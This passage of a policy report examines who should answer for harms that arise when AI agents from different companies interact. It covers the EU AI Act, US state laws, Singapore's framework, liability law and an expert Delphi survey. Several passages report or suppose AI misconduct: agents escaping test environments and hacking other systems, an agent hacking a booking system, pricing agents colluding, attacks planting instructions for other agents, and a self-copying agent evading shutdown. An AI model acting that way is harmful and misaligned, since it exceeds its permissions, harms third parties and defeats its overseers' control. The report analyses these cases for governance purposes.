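Financial supervision shows how hard it is to manage a system by watching its largest members, but the comparison understates what a duty on a model provider could achieve. Such a duty can change the behaviour of agents that thousands of other companies run, as the RealPage settlement changes the software that many landlords use. When the Council designated AIG, stricter supervision applied to AIG's own business, and AIG never had that kind of control over other insurers.

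## What current AI law asks of central providers and of everyone else

The EU's AI Act places duties on model providers, companies that build AI products, and deployers, so on paper it covers both central providers and the wider ecosystem. As of December 2026, however, most of the duties on builders and deployers do not yet apply. California and New York regulate a few large developers, while Singapore has published voluntary guidance for every organisation that uses agents.

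### What applies in the EU in December 2026

The Act's most detailed rules for AI products cover high-risk systems. A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, such as medical devices, or if its intended purpose falls within one of eight listed areas, including employment, education and critical infrastructure.

Most of these rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), an amending law, postponed them when it entered into force on 27 July, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Deployers' duties now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed purposes and on 2 August 2028 for regulated products, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 26* notes. The Omnibus's recitals explain that technical standards and national authorities were not ready,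 which made compliance harder than lawmakers had expected.

The duties on model providers were not postponed and have applied since August 2025. Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to demand information, obtain access to a model or order its recall. Providers have until August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice*.

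For now, the EU relies mainly on a duty on central providers. In the game between a provider and a specialist, a rule for the provider alone never made the product less safe, so the delay won't necessarily reduce safety. But the delay leaves most deployers with no duty under the Act to monitor their agents.

One new rule already applies to both groups. According to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, by the Slovenian regulator AKOS, the Act has since 2 December banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. A provider may not sell a system that predictably generates such material unless the system has adequate safeguards, and a deployer may not use any system for that purpose. Lawmakers could write this rule because the harm is recognisable in a single system's output, which is rarely true of harms that arise when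 systems interact.

### Duties on providers of the most capable models

The Act's strictest duties for models cover those with "systemic risk". The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can add others, as Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable* explains. Under artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, which reproduces the law, the providers of these models must

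1. test the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
2. assess and reduce systemic risks from its development, sale or use;
3. track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office;
4. protect the model and the computers it runs on from attack.

Providers can show that they comply by following a code of practice or by demonstrating another adequate method to the Commission. The safety and security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) requires providers that sign up to report to the AI Office on a model's risks and safeguards before releasing it, and to justify the release. They must update the report at least every six months if the model is among their most capable and has changed. They must also give enough independent evaluators free access to the model.

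The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm.

| What the model's involvement led to | Deadline for the first report |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | 5 days |
| A person's death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days |

Indirect involvement counts, so a provider cannot wait for proof that its model was at fault. This makes the duty better suited to interaction harms than one that depends on a malfunction. But the deadline starts only when the provider learns that its model was involved. Providers must therefore check sources beyond their own records, such as news reports and incident databases, and make it easy for customers to report problems, though the deadline never starts if they still don't learn of their model's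 involvement.

### Whether the Code covers other companies' agents

Tech Policy Press' *A Wakeup Call for Governance of Multiagent AI Interactions* calls the Code the first governance framework to acknowledge the risks of interaction between agents. The Code lists collusion, miscoordination and conflict with other AI systems as possible sources of systemic risk, and doesn't limit this to systems from the same company. But that alone doesn't require a provider to test its model with a competitor's agents.

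A provider first lists the risks its model could pose to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. It then examines the nature and sources of each risk, including interactions with other AI, and decides which risks are systemic. Four risks always go on to detailed analysis and testing: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; loss of human control over a model; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. Other risks, such as shortages and price rises, go on only if the provider decides they are systemic.

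To count as systemic, any other risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This condition excludes many interaction harms. In laboratory tests, pricing agents using GPT-4 kept prices high, so a provider could reasonably conclude that its newest model does not create that risk. An agent needs even less capability to hold three train seats. Wide use of a model can make a harm more serious, but under the Code it doesn't by itself make a risk systemic.

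Collusion might still matter within one of the four risks, for instance if agents helped one another evade human control. Under the Code, providers should also consider the software they can reasonably foresee others building around the model. For example, a provider could simulate a market in which its agents interact with other agents.

After release, a provider that runs its own agent must monitor the model inside it. To monitor its model in customers' agents, the provider can choose from a list of methods, such as user feedback or privacy-preserving analysis of requests. The Code mentions ways for agents to identify themselves and tools for monitoring incidents among agents, but only as examples of safeguards. So although a provider must consider interactions with other companies' agents, it can comply without observing any of those interactions.

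### Tests before release

An agent can also affect other companies' systems before anyone deploys it. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on 4 December 2026 that the Commission plans to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI. Both had disclosed that agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. According to The Next Web, some lawyers argue that the Act does not cover such tests.

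Their argument rests on Article 2(8) of the AI Act (reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), which exempts research, testing and development before a model or system reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions". The Act defines real-world testing as a deliberate trial outside a laboratory or simulation. An agent that escapes and hacks an outside company does not meet that definition, even though it affects the real world, because the escape is neither deliberate nor a trial.

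Article 55 supports the Commission's view, since it expressly includes risks from a model's development. The exemption also covers only the time before release, so it is harder to apply to a test of a model already on sale. Schnurr (2026) warns in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* that ordinary trials with users would become very burdensome if every outside test triggered the full rules, but that a generous exemption could undermine the Act. During an internal test there is no deployer, so if the exemption does apply, nobody has a duty under the Act to prevent the agent from harming others.

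### Duties on deployers, builders and suppliers

*Article 26* of the AI Act will require deployers of high-risk systems to follow the provider's instructions, assign trained people to oversee the system, monitor how it works and keep its logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system poses a risk even when used as instructed, they will have to suspend its use and inform the provider and the authorities.

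These duties apply to deployers of every size, but the list of high-risk purposes does not include booking a train or setting the price of a product. The Act also exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, so the stranded travellers would have no duties as deployers even if lawmakers added travel bookings to the list.

Under AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, another company takes over the provider's duties for a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, modifies it substantially, or gives an ordinary AI system a high-risk purpose. For example, a firm that turns a general assistant into a tool for ranking job applicants becomes the provider of that tool. The assistant's original provider must then give the firm technical documents, information about known failures and access for testing, unless it had clearly ruled out high-risk uses.

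According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, someone who modifies a general-purpose model becomes a model provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original. For a model trained with 3 × 10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵. Removing a model's safeguards takes far less computation, so a company that does this will rarely take on a model provider's duties.

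Article 25 also requires the provider of a high-risk system to make written agreements with the suppliers of its models and tools, so that it gets the information it needs. Free and open-source tools are exempt, but general-purpose models are not. Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, points out that these agreements are difficult to make when an agent chooses an outside service while it is running. A search engine's operator, for example, may not know that a high-risk system is using it, and has had no chance to sign an agreement with the system's provider.

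According to CERRE, the Act also "barely contemplates" cloud companies and model platforms, although these influential intermediaries could be pivotal for monitoring risk.

The high-risk duties may miss a harm that arises when AI systems interact, even where all of those duties apply. Schnurr imagines a hospital that connects AI systems from four vendors. One system scores each patient's risk before surgery. Another uses that score to set its alarm on the ward afterwards, making it more sensitive for high-risk patients.

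The first vendor releases an update that makes the scores more accurate for elderly patients. It had described such updates in its original safety assessment, so the law probably does not require a new assessment. But the alarm system was designed around the old scores and may now perform worse, although nobody has changed it. Schnurr finds no obvious answer to the question of who is responsible. The hospital is the only party that sees all four systems, and it will have to monitor each of them, but Article 26 does not expressly require it to test them together.

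### California, New York and Singapore

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act impose duties only on companies that develop very large models. Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, instead addresses the organisations that deploy agents. Srinivasan, writing for the *Berkeley Technology Law Journal*, calls it the first government framework specifically about agentic AI.

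| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | Singapore's framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, with extra duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Developers above both of those thresholds | Any organisation that deploys agents |
| What they must report | Critical safety incidents, such as a loss of control that injures someone | Similar incidents | Nothing |
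| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury | 72 hours | None |
| Status in December 2026 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Applies from 1 January 2027 | Voluntary |

The American threshold for computation is ten times the EU's. SB 53 also requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to send the state summaries of their assessments of the risks from using their models internally. California's law therefore expressly covers some activity inside the company, while it is disputed whether EU law does.

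But SB 53 covers far fewer kinds of harm. A catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also have done one of a few listed things, such as helping to make a weapon of mass destruction, evading its developer's control, or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law excludes harm that a model causes in combination with other software, unless the model materially contributed to it.

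Some harms that involve several companies' agents could still be covered despite that exclusion, but the shortage after the storm would not be. If each of the 5,000 stranded travellers lost $200, the total would be $1 million, a thousandth of the threshold. Holding three seats is also not on the list of dangerous conduct.

Singapore's framework discusses interaction harms more directly. It warns that one agent's mistake can spread to others and that agents may compete or coordinate in ways nobody intended. It advises organisations to limit the tools and data that agents can use, decide which actions need a person's approval, and monitor agents after launch. It also advises them to agree with model developers and other suppliers on who is responsible for what.

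This advice covers the deployers that the American laws leave out, but Singapore attaches no penalty to ignoring it.

### Three agents and a delivery of roses

In an invented example, a florist in the EU orders roses worth €20,000 from a wholesaler. The roses are in another company's cold store, and a haulier is due to collect them. All three companies use AI agents, each built on a different provider's model.

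1. The cold store's agent moves the roses to an uncooled loading bay four hours before the scheduled collection.
2. The haulier's agent then postpones the collection by eight hours so that one lorry can make two deliveries. The haulier's contract allows this.
3. The wholesaler's agent accepts the new time, because the roses will still arrive on the promised day. Nobody tells the cold store's agent.

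The roses spend twelve hours in the warm bay and wilt. Each agent worked as its owner intended.

| | Must notice under the AI Act | Must report under the AI Act | Must pay the florist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model providers | Only systemic risks | Only serious incidents they learn of | Unlikely |
| Wholesaler | No | No | Probably, under the sales contract |
| Cold store | No | No | Perhaps, if it was careless |
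| Haulier | No | No | Unlikely |

Each model provider would at most see a request in which an agent made a sensible choice. Wilted roses are unlikely to count as "serious harm to property", so the 15-day deadline probably does not apply. It might apply if the goods had been vaccines worth €20 million, but a provider would first have to find out that its model was involved.

If the law treated all three agents as high-risk and the postponed duties were already in force, each company would have to monitor its own agent and keep its logs. Each log would show normal operation. The cause would become clear only if someone compared the time the roses left the cold room with the new collection time, and no company would have a duty to do that. An authority could ask all three for their logs, but only after someone had told it about the loss.

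The AI Act's fines would not compensate the florist, who would have to rely on other law. The simplest claim is against the wholesaler, which promised fresh roses and delivered wilted ones. The wholesaler could then try to recover the money from the cold store. The result would depend largely on whether their contract required the cold store to keep the roses cool until the scheduled collection or until the lorry arrived.

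### Whether liability law can adapt

Contracts help less when agents choose their own business partners. Srinivasan argues that liability disperses when one company's agent passes a task to a second company's agent, which calls a third. US product liability law assumes that a manufacturer chose the parts of its product, but here an agent chose them while running. The rules that make employers answer for their staff depend on someone having authorised the act. To divide blame among several companies, a court needs to know what each contributed, and often nobody has recorded what the agents told one another.

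California's AB 316, in force since January 2026, bars a company from arguing in its defense that its AI caused the harm autonomously. Srinivasan objects that the law does not determine which of three companies should pay.

This problem is more serious for some victims than others. Suppose the wholesaler's agent had found the cold store that morning and accepted its standard terms without telling anyone. The florist could still claim from the wholesaler, whose promise of fresh roses did not depend on who stored them. But the wholesaler might struggle to find out what happened or to recover its loss.

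In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, two law professors give reasons to expect that existing law can handle harm caused by AI. Ryan Calo thinks US courts are unlikely to make AI companies pay for harm regardless of fault, but he thinks negligence law can still push the companies towards better testing and controls, as it has in computer security. Anat Lior argues that courts can find fault without understanding a model's inner workings. If a self-driving car runs a red light, for example, a court can infer fault from that alone.

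The red light is an easy case because there is one car and a clear rule. In the roses example, none of the three agents broke a rule, but a court could still ask whether a careful cold store operator would leave flowers in a warm bay without checking that the lorry was on its way. The cold store's agent did what its owner wanted, but the owner may have been careless in giving it that goal. So a company can be at fault for an interaction harm even when no AI system was faulty, and negligence law is more useful than the dispersal argument implies.

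Finding that company requires evidence, so Srinivasan proposes a legal duty to record every handover between agents, including who built each one. She also suggests that courts could presume the developer of the coordinating agent to be mainly responsible unless that developer shows otherwise. The developer would then have a reason to choose its partners carefully and demand records from them, and the victim would know whom to sue first.

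The EU's new product liability directive covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. When courts assess whether a product is defective, they must consider the foreseeable effects of other products used with it. An agent that reacts dangerously to other common agents could therefore be defective even if it works well alone. But the directive compensates individuals, not businesses, so the florist could not claim under it.

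Other victims have no contract to rely on, and no one is at fault for their loss. The travellers stranded after the storm have no contract with the people whose agents held the spare seats. No agent broke a rule, and no court would call the holds careless. Perfect logs would show who held every seat, but they would not give anyone a claim. By contrast, Axios describes an Australian case in which a user asked an agent to get a place in a full fitness class, and the agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else. The person who lost the place can point to the agent that took it and to a rule that it broke.

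The same is true of shoppers who pay more because two pricing agents independently learned not to undercut each other. Liability discourages only conduct that the law or a contract already forbids, so someone has to set the limit first. If the booking system's terms allowed only one hold per traveller, a second hold would clearly breach them, and the operator could cancel it without going to court.

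## Where experts place responsibility

Courts can enforce a limit on agents only after someone has set it, and current law often leaves open who should. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 specialists from 37 countries how responsible seven kinds of actor are for addressing each of 24 AI risks. One of these, "multi-agent risks", is close to what this report means by interaction harm. Another, "competitive dynamics", is the danger that companies or states racing one another will release unsafe systems.

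### Three rounds of questions

The researchers used the Delphi method, in which a panel answers the same questions over several rounds and sees the anonymized results after each one. Anonymity lets panelists learn from one another's reasons without deferring to whoever is most senior.

1. In September 2025, the experts gave their ratings and could add written reasons.
2. In October, they saw charts of everyone's ratings along with the written reasons, and could change their answers.
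3. In November, they did this again with the October results.

For example, one expert who had rated schools as minimally vulnerable to multi-agent risks changed the rating to highly vulnerable, agreeing with other experts' comments. But the form already contained each person's earlier answers, so an expert who was short of time could leave them unchanged. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds.

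To join, an expert needed two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research or policy. Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about. Of the 227 who named a type of employer, 102 worked at universities, 12 in government and 9 at companies that build the most advanced models, so probably few have seen a model provider's internal records. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia paid for the study and reviewed its design but had no influence on the results. Under the study's definitions, a bank would usually be a deployer, so the Commonwealth Bank has some interest in who is assigned responsibility.

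The panel also finished two months before Moltbook opened, when there was little public evidence of how thousands of agents with different owners behave together.

### Three ideas in one rating

The experts rated responsibility from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Saeri and colleagues told them to consider three things:

- obligation, or how far the actor should take the lead in addressing the risk;
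- capability, or how far it has the skills and resources to do so;
- causal influence, or how far it causes or contributes to the harm.

Since each expert gave a single number, the same rating can reflect different opinions. For example, two experts might rate the provider whose model ran 40% of the travellers' agents after the storm. One might give it 5 for obligation, 5 for capability and 2 for causal influence, because most of the agents ran on other models. The other might give it 2 for obligation, thinking that only a lawmaker should decide who gets a seat, but 5 for capability and 5 for causal influence, because they think the provider's training caused the hoarding. If both averaged their three scores, both would answer 4, and the survey would show agreement even though they disagree about whether the provider should have to do anything.

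None of the three parts is quite the same as visibility or control. For example, an actor with excellent engineers and plenty of money has capability in the study's sense, but may still not receive the records that would reveal a shortage.

### Developers and governments at the top

The panel's median responsibility ratings for general-purpose developers (called model providers elsewhere in this discussion) were 4 to 5 on nearly all of the 24 risks. Ratings for "governance actors", meaning governments, regulators and standards bodies, were also 4 to 5 on most risks. The panel rated the public 2 to 3 and held users at most moderately responsible, although it considered both groups highly or extremely vulnerable to almost every risk.

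The panel rated infrastructure providers, which supply computing power, cloud services or data, among the least vulnerable and gave them comparatively low responsibility. But Saeri and colleagues also write that deployers and infrastructure providers have moderate to high responsibility for many risks, so the panel did not hold only developers and governments responsible.

In these results, "consensus" means that at least 90% of the ratings were within one point of the median and that a minimum share were at the median itself. A consensus at 4 can therefore include experts who chose 3 or 5. The paper's methods section sets the minimum share at more than 60%, but its supplement sets it at more than 50%. If 55 of 100 experts chose 4 and another 40 chose 3 or 5, there would be a consensus under the supplement's rule but not under the methods section's.

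The experts agreed most on who was primarily responsible and less in the middle of the scale. This is partly because a median of 5 means at least half of them chose 5, which nearly meets the second condition.

### Multi-agent risks compared with dangerous capabilities

Dangerous capabilities can include deceiving people, helping to build weapons and a model copying itself to other computers. The case for a duty on model providers is strongest for these capabilities, because a provider can test for them before release. If experts assigned responsibility according to who can see and stop a harm, they would probably rate developers as more responsible for dangerous capabilities than for multi-agent risks.

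| | Dangerous capabilities | Competitive dynamics | Multi-agent risks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts who said they knew the subject | 120 | 68 | 109 |
| Average severity, from 1 to 5 | 3.49 | 3.49 | At most 3.44 |
| Chance of catastrophe by 2030 if organisations and governments make practical efforts | 12% | 7% | 5–10% |

The ratings for each actor on each risk are in the study's public data and in an interactive chart on MIT's *Delphi findings* page. The paper's text mostly summarises them across risks. It reports that consensus on developers' high responsibility was especially common for malicious use and AI system safety. The study's taxonomy puts both dangerous capabilities and multi-agent risks under system safety, so developers probably received a high rating for multi-agent risks. The summary isn't enough to confirm this, because "nearly all" and "most" allow exceptions. The taxonomy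 puts competitive dynamics in a different group, socioeconomic and environmental harm.

Saeri and colleagues single out one dispute about multi-agent risks, over whether infrastructure providers should be held responsible for them. They say the answer depends on how much weight one gives direct and distant causes, and on where in the supply chain liability should fall. One panellist rated these providers highly responsible because agents' requests to outside tools pass through their networks. Governments could therefore press them to require authentication for sensitive requests. After the storm, authentication would have helped the booking system enforce a cap only if it also identified the traveller each agent was acting for.

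A high rating for developers on competitive dynamics would be weak evidence about responsibility for interaction harms, because developers are the ones racing. They can see the race and each can slow down, although a company that does so alone may lose customers. One expert thought a little coordination would be enough. Developers could set up a jointly owned insurance company to fund safety research, set minimum standards and police one another. This would create a central body where none exists, but it would work only if the main competitors joined. The same expert was less confident about races between countries.

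Even the category of multi-agent risks is broader than interaction harm. It includes collusion and cascading failures, but also new security weaknesses that a criminal could exploit. An expert thinking of agents that carry out a cyberattack together had good reason to name the developer, because the developer can refuse to serve the attacker. That rating would not be evidence about who is responsible for hoarded seats.

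### Why the panel looked upstream

Several experts argued that preventing a problem at its source works better than having many people react to it later. One rated developers as primarily responsible because they choose a model's design and default settings. The same reasoning applies to harms such as seat hoarding, where many owners might keep the default behavior the developer trained.

Saeri and colleagues add that one safeguard in a model can reduce several risks at once, since the same model can write malware and spread false information. They argue that measures by deployers or users would come too late or be too small to prevent the worst harm from dangerous capabilities, cyberattacks and models that pursue their own goals. They don't include multi-agent risks here, and the argument is much weaker for those risks, since the booking system's cap would have come in time and been sufficient.

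Another expert argued for upstream duties in general by comparing AI with social media, where individuals share false information but the platforms are "the best point of intervention". But a social media platform is a shared venue, so the comparison supports duties on Moltbook's operator more than duties on Anthropic or OpenAI.

Some panellists objected to placing so much responsibility on developers. On discrimination, one compared a general-purpose model to a knife, arguing that if the law held knife manufacturers more responsible than the people who commit knife crimes, manufacturers would eventually make only blunt knives, and criminals would use clubs. On job losses, another argued that a call centre that replaces its staff with chatbots should be responsible for the lost jobs, not the company that made the chatbots. A third, on unreliable systems, considered the deployer primarily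 responsible for choosing a suitable system, but still raised the developer's responsibility rating because developers should explain their models' limits better.

The knife comparison applies only if a safeguard would ruin the product and someone intends harm. A limit of one hold would take away a traveller's two spare options, a real but small loss, and nobody in that example intended to strand anyone.

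### Responsibility shared by everyone

When more actors share responsibility, one may catch what another misses. Saeri and colleagues call this defence in depth, but they also warn of an "accountability sink", where many actors share responsibility and none ends up holding it. They conclude that developers and governance bodies should keep primary responsibility and that other actors should add further layers of defence. Philosophers have defended sharing responsibility more equally.

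The wilted roses are an example of an accountability sink, because no company had a duty to notice that the two agents' schedules clashed. Making one party responsible would have helped, but a model provider would have been a poor choice because none of the three providers had both schedules. The danger of an accountability sink is a reason to make someone responsible, but it doesn't determine who that should be.

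Some experts doubted that anyone could take on the role. One imagined 100 or 200 agents linked across the United States, Europe and Asia, and asked who could audit them. Another feared that society would depend so heavily on millions of interacting agents that nobody could turn them off to find a fault. A more optimistic expert thought such systems mainly make other risks worse, and expected familiar remedies to work, such as proper controls on each deployed system and more transparency about what agents say to one another. Those remedies would miss the pricing agents in the laboratory, which kept prices high without exchanging messages.

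Relying on both developers and governments also has a weakness. Saeri and colleagues point out that competition discourages developers from being careful and tempts them to lobby for weaker rules. Suppose developers and regulators each miss one serious problem in ten. If their failures are unrelated, both will miss only one problem in a hundred. If the developers' lobbying weakens the regulators, the two will tend to fail together, and the figure could approach one in ten. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, therefore calls for enforceable rules rather than relying on voluntary action.

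### No place for the booking system

The seven kinds of actor are general-purpose developers, specialised developers, deployers, infrastructure providers, governance actors, users and affected stakeholders. Operators of shared venues have no category of their own.

A company that runs a booking system containing no AI is hard to place in the panel's categories. It doesn't develop or deploy AI, supply computing power or training data, make law, or use an agent. The closest category may be "affected stakeholder", an organisation indirectly affected by AI decisions, and the panel gave that group little responsibility. Yet the booking company was the only one that could have prevented the whole shortage. A marketplace where AI agents trade would be just as hard to classify, unless it used AI itself.

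Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that some of their categories combine different kinds of actors, such as suppliers of data and suppliers of computing power. For interaction harms, the lack of a category for venues matters more. Experts who believed that venues should act had no obvious way to record that view, so a high rating for developers does not mean that the panel preferred developers to venues.

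### Who should act and whose action would work

Saeri and colleagues did not ask which measures would succeed, what they would cost or how easily anyone could reduce each risk. They describe disagreement about responsibility as largely normative, so more data would not settle it. Two experts could agree that a provider's limit on holds would get more people home and still disagree about whether the provider ought to impose it.

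The ratings are still some evidence against the strong version of the objection, which holds that duties on central actors are useless against interaction harms. Each rating covers capability, causal influence and obligation. If experts averaged the three, an actor they gave 1 for both capability and causal influence could not reach 4, even with a 5 for obligation. So if developers did score at least 4 on multi-agent risks, most of the experts probably did not think them powerless. But experts who believe developers can do something could still accept the weak version, which says only that duties on them are not enough.

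In the part of the study closest to a test of effectiveness, the experts imagined "pragmatic and cost-effective efforts" by organisations and governments. On average, they thought such efforts would lower the chance of a catastrophe from dangerous capabilities from 21.5% to 12%, and from competitive dynamics from 16.6% to 7%. The proportional reduction was larger for competitive dynamics, so the panel did not treat a problem between several actors as especially hard to reduce. But the question named no measures and no particular actor, and different experts may have imagined different policies, so the reductions can't be credited to duties on developers. The estimates also concern disasters with, for example, more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which are far larger than a disruption such as a night without trains.

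A separate survey, *Expert Survey* (2025), did cover what is achievable, but in research. Specialists rated areas of AI safety and security research for importance and for tractability, meaning how much progress was possible in two years with $10 million. Each area's score was the product of the two ratings, up to a maximum of 25, so an important area could still rank low if it was rated less tractable. Research on interactions between agents consistently ranked high, while eight other areas rated as highly important were not considered tractable on that budget.

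This suggests that specialists expect a modest investment to produce useful methods, but a method's value depends on who can apply it. For instance, a marketplace could make better use of a tool for detecting collusion than most model providers.

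## Settings with no central actor, and the duties proposed for everyone

A marketplace can use a collusion detector only on the agents that trade there. Many agents will instead interact on the open internet, which nobody runs. If duties on central companies can't cover these agents, the obvious alternative is to place duties on everyone who uses an agent.

### Three tiers of shared rules

In their study for the Australian government, Reid and colleagues sort deployments into three tiers by the minimum set of rules that any two interacting agents share.

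| Tier | Shared rules | Who can apply controls | A failure that becomes possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organisation governs every agent | That organisation | One agent misreads another's request |
| Federated governance | Several organisations accept common rules | Each organisation for its own agents, and whoever runs the shared system | Agents exhaust a resource they share |
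| Open environment | No rules bind everyone | Each organisation for its own agents | One agent poses as many |

The examples show how the range of available controls narrows. In a company that governs all its agents, a chatbot sends a booking agent a request for flights to a conference in Sydney but leaves out the departure airport. The booking agent treats the traveller as an executive at head office, so the traveller, a contractor, gets a business-class ticket from the wrong city. The company can fix this on its own by requiring the chatbot to fill in a form and the booking agent to stop when a field is empty.

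Under federated governance, a company lets its purchasing agent spend $20,000 in an online marketplace, then corrects the limit to the $10,000 it intended. The agent checked its limit only at the start of a negotiation that lasted several days, so it agrees to a price above $10,000. The buyer cannot simply cancel, because the seller is a separate company that may already have set the goods aside, so the buyer has to use the marketplace's dispute process. The marketplace could reduce such mistakes by adding a cooling-off period before each sale becomes final.

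An open environment has no dispute process or shared cooling-off period, but a company can still restrict its own agents. It can treat every outside agent as possibly hostile, limit how much its agents spend, and stop them if they act unusually fast. Reid and colleagues prescribe these same precautions for nearly every interaction failure in open environments. The more specific remedies they add mostly depend on public infrastructure that is still immature or doesn't exist.

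They also write that a company chooses its tier by deciding where to deploy. But their warning about customers' agents suggests that a company can change tier by accident. A business that builds a chatbot for human customers is dealing with outside agents as soon as one customer sends one, and it may be unable to tell.

### Failures that no existing actor covers

Reid and colleagues identify four gaps that no single company can close, and that voluntary groups of companies may not be able to close either:

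- nobody can issue identities to all agents in an open environment, or cancel them;
- no operator can halt a failure that is spreading across several platforms;
- companies find failures internally and mostly keep them to themselves;
- some harms come from many reasonable actions, with no main contributor whom a victim could sue.

Reid and colleagues identify these gaps for lawmakers but don't recommend policies. Some of the gaps would be easier to close than others. A legislature could now require companies to report failures, as the EU already does for some model providers. A worldwide system of agent identities would need many governments or most of the industry to cooperate.

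The study relies partly on hypothetical examples, including the Sydney flight and the $20,000 limit. Other hypothetical examples include sellers' agents that keep prices high, a poisoned directory of tools and an agent that invents its own good reviews. Reid and colleagues write that nobody has yet observed agents capturing or rewriting shared infrastructure at scale, and they describe their work as exploring possibilities rather than forecasting. They do have evidence of real attacks, including an assessment of Moltbook that found 506 attempts in 72 hours to plant instructions for other agents. But attacks are deliberate, so they are weak evidence about harms that nobody intends. The study is therefore a better guide to which controls would be missing than to how often the harm would occur.

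It also leaves out interactions between two private users' agents. These have no organisation on either side and are the most likely to lack a hub.

### When no central party exists

The claim that no central actor can prevent a harm may mean that no such actor exists, that the actor lacks the necessary information, or that it could prevent the harm only by refusing ordinary, lawful customers. People often confuse these situations, although they call for different remedies.

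Suppose two people run agents on their home computers, using downloaded models, and the agents arrange the sale of a bicycle by messaging each other directly. No model provider receives their requests, and no marketplace carries the offer. If millions of agents traded like this and learned to keep prices high, nobody would have the records needed to detect it.

Agents are also beginning to build the places where they meet. In the AI Village, the public experiment in which agents spread word of an invented contact list, agents set up a code repository so that outside agents could find and contact them, and added themselves to public directories of agents. Agents also commonly connect to outside software through MCP servers. Reid and colleagues cite a finding by the UK's AI Security Institute that the share of tools available through these servers with signs of AI authorship rose from 6% in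 early 2025 to 62% a year later.

Even so, the Village's repository is on GitHub, a Microsoft company that could remove it. An agent that no central party seems to control may still depend on one for storage, computing power or payments.

The hardest case is an agent that copies itself, obtains computing power and avoids being shut down. Its copies could keep running after the owner thinks they have stopped. A deployer can reduce this risk beforehand by capping the agent's spending and the number of copies it may make, or by using a less capable model. Once the copies have spread, nobody has the authority to stop them all. Hosting companies can cut off copies that rent servers, and payment companies can refuse to process their payments. When copies run on hijacked computers, there is no contract to end, so defenders have to find the machines one by one, as they do with other malware.

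### When a central party lacks information

A card network processes every purchase made with its cards, but it has not usually been able to tell whether the cardholder or the cardholder's agent was buying. In January 2026 Mastercard launched Agent Pay in Australia. When an agent pays through it, the shop, its bank and the cardholder's bank can tell that the buyer was an agent.

With records like these, someone could count how many agents are buying up a scarce product. The hub already existed and lacked only one piece of information, which a law could have required it to collect. The new records would still not have revealed the shortage after the storm, because the agents held seats without paying for them and only the booking system recorded the holds.

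### When prevention would mean refusing lawful customers

Suppose an insurer replaces most of its claims staff with agents. Customers get their money sooner, and the insurer breaks no law. Thousands of other companies do the same. A large model provider can see this happening in its usage data, but could prevent it only by turning away customers who are doing nothing wrong.

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in the position paper *Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment* that the combined effect of such decisions could be disastrous. They start from the fact that economies, cultures and governments have always depended on people. Companies need workers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have a reason to keep people fairly content. As AI takes over more of this work, that reason weakens. People may keep the right to vote and to choose what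 they buy, but they have less to withhold if institutions ignore them.

Losing human influence in one area can speed up its loss in another. People who no longer earn wages have less influence over politicians, who then have less reason to protect those people's incomes. If AI also produces most of what people read and watch, ideas that harm people may spread more easily, because a culture would no longer depend on productive members. Kulveit and colleagues think the process could end in a permanent loss of human influence without any AI system seizing power.

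Competition makes it hard for one company to opt out. Reid and colleagues, who put the subject outside the scope of their study, note that arrangements run entirely by agents may outcompete those that keep a person involved, because the former are faster and more efficient. The harm only loosely fits the definition of an interaction harm, because the pressure comes from companies copying or outbidding their rivals, and the insurers' agents need not affect one another.

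*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) concludes that much of the remedy would also have to happen downstream of the model provider, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

### How convincing the disempowerment argument is

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, objects that people can lose their wages and still receive the economy's income. If AI systems do all the work and earn nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. If AI systems did earn money, governments could tax it. Davidson instead expects that either a small group of people will end up with most of the power, or AI systems will work against their owners, which is a familiar worry about misaligned AI. Davidson guesses that everybody losing control of AI that serves its owners well is about ten times less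 likely than either of these outcomes.

This objection is strong against the claim that all humans would lose power, but it does little to show that people who own no capital would be safe. They would lose their wages and gain nothing, which Davidson accepts is a real risk. Ownership also protects people only while a state enforces it, and Kulveit and colleagues expect states to become less dependent on their citizens.

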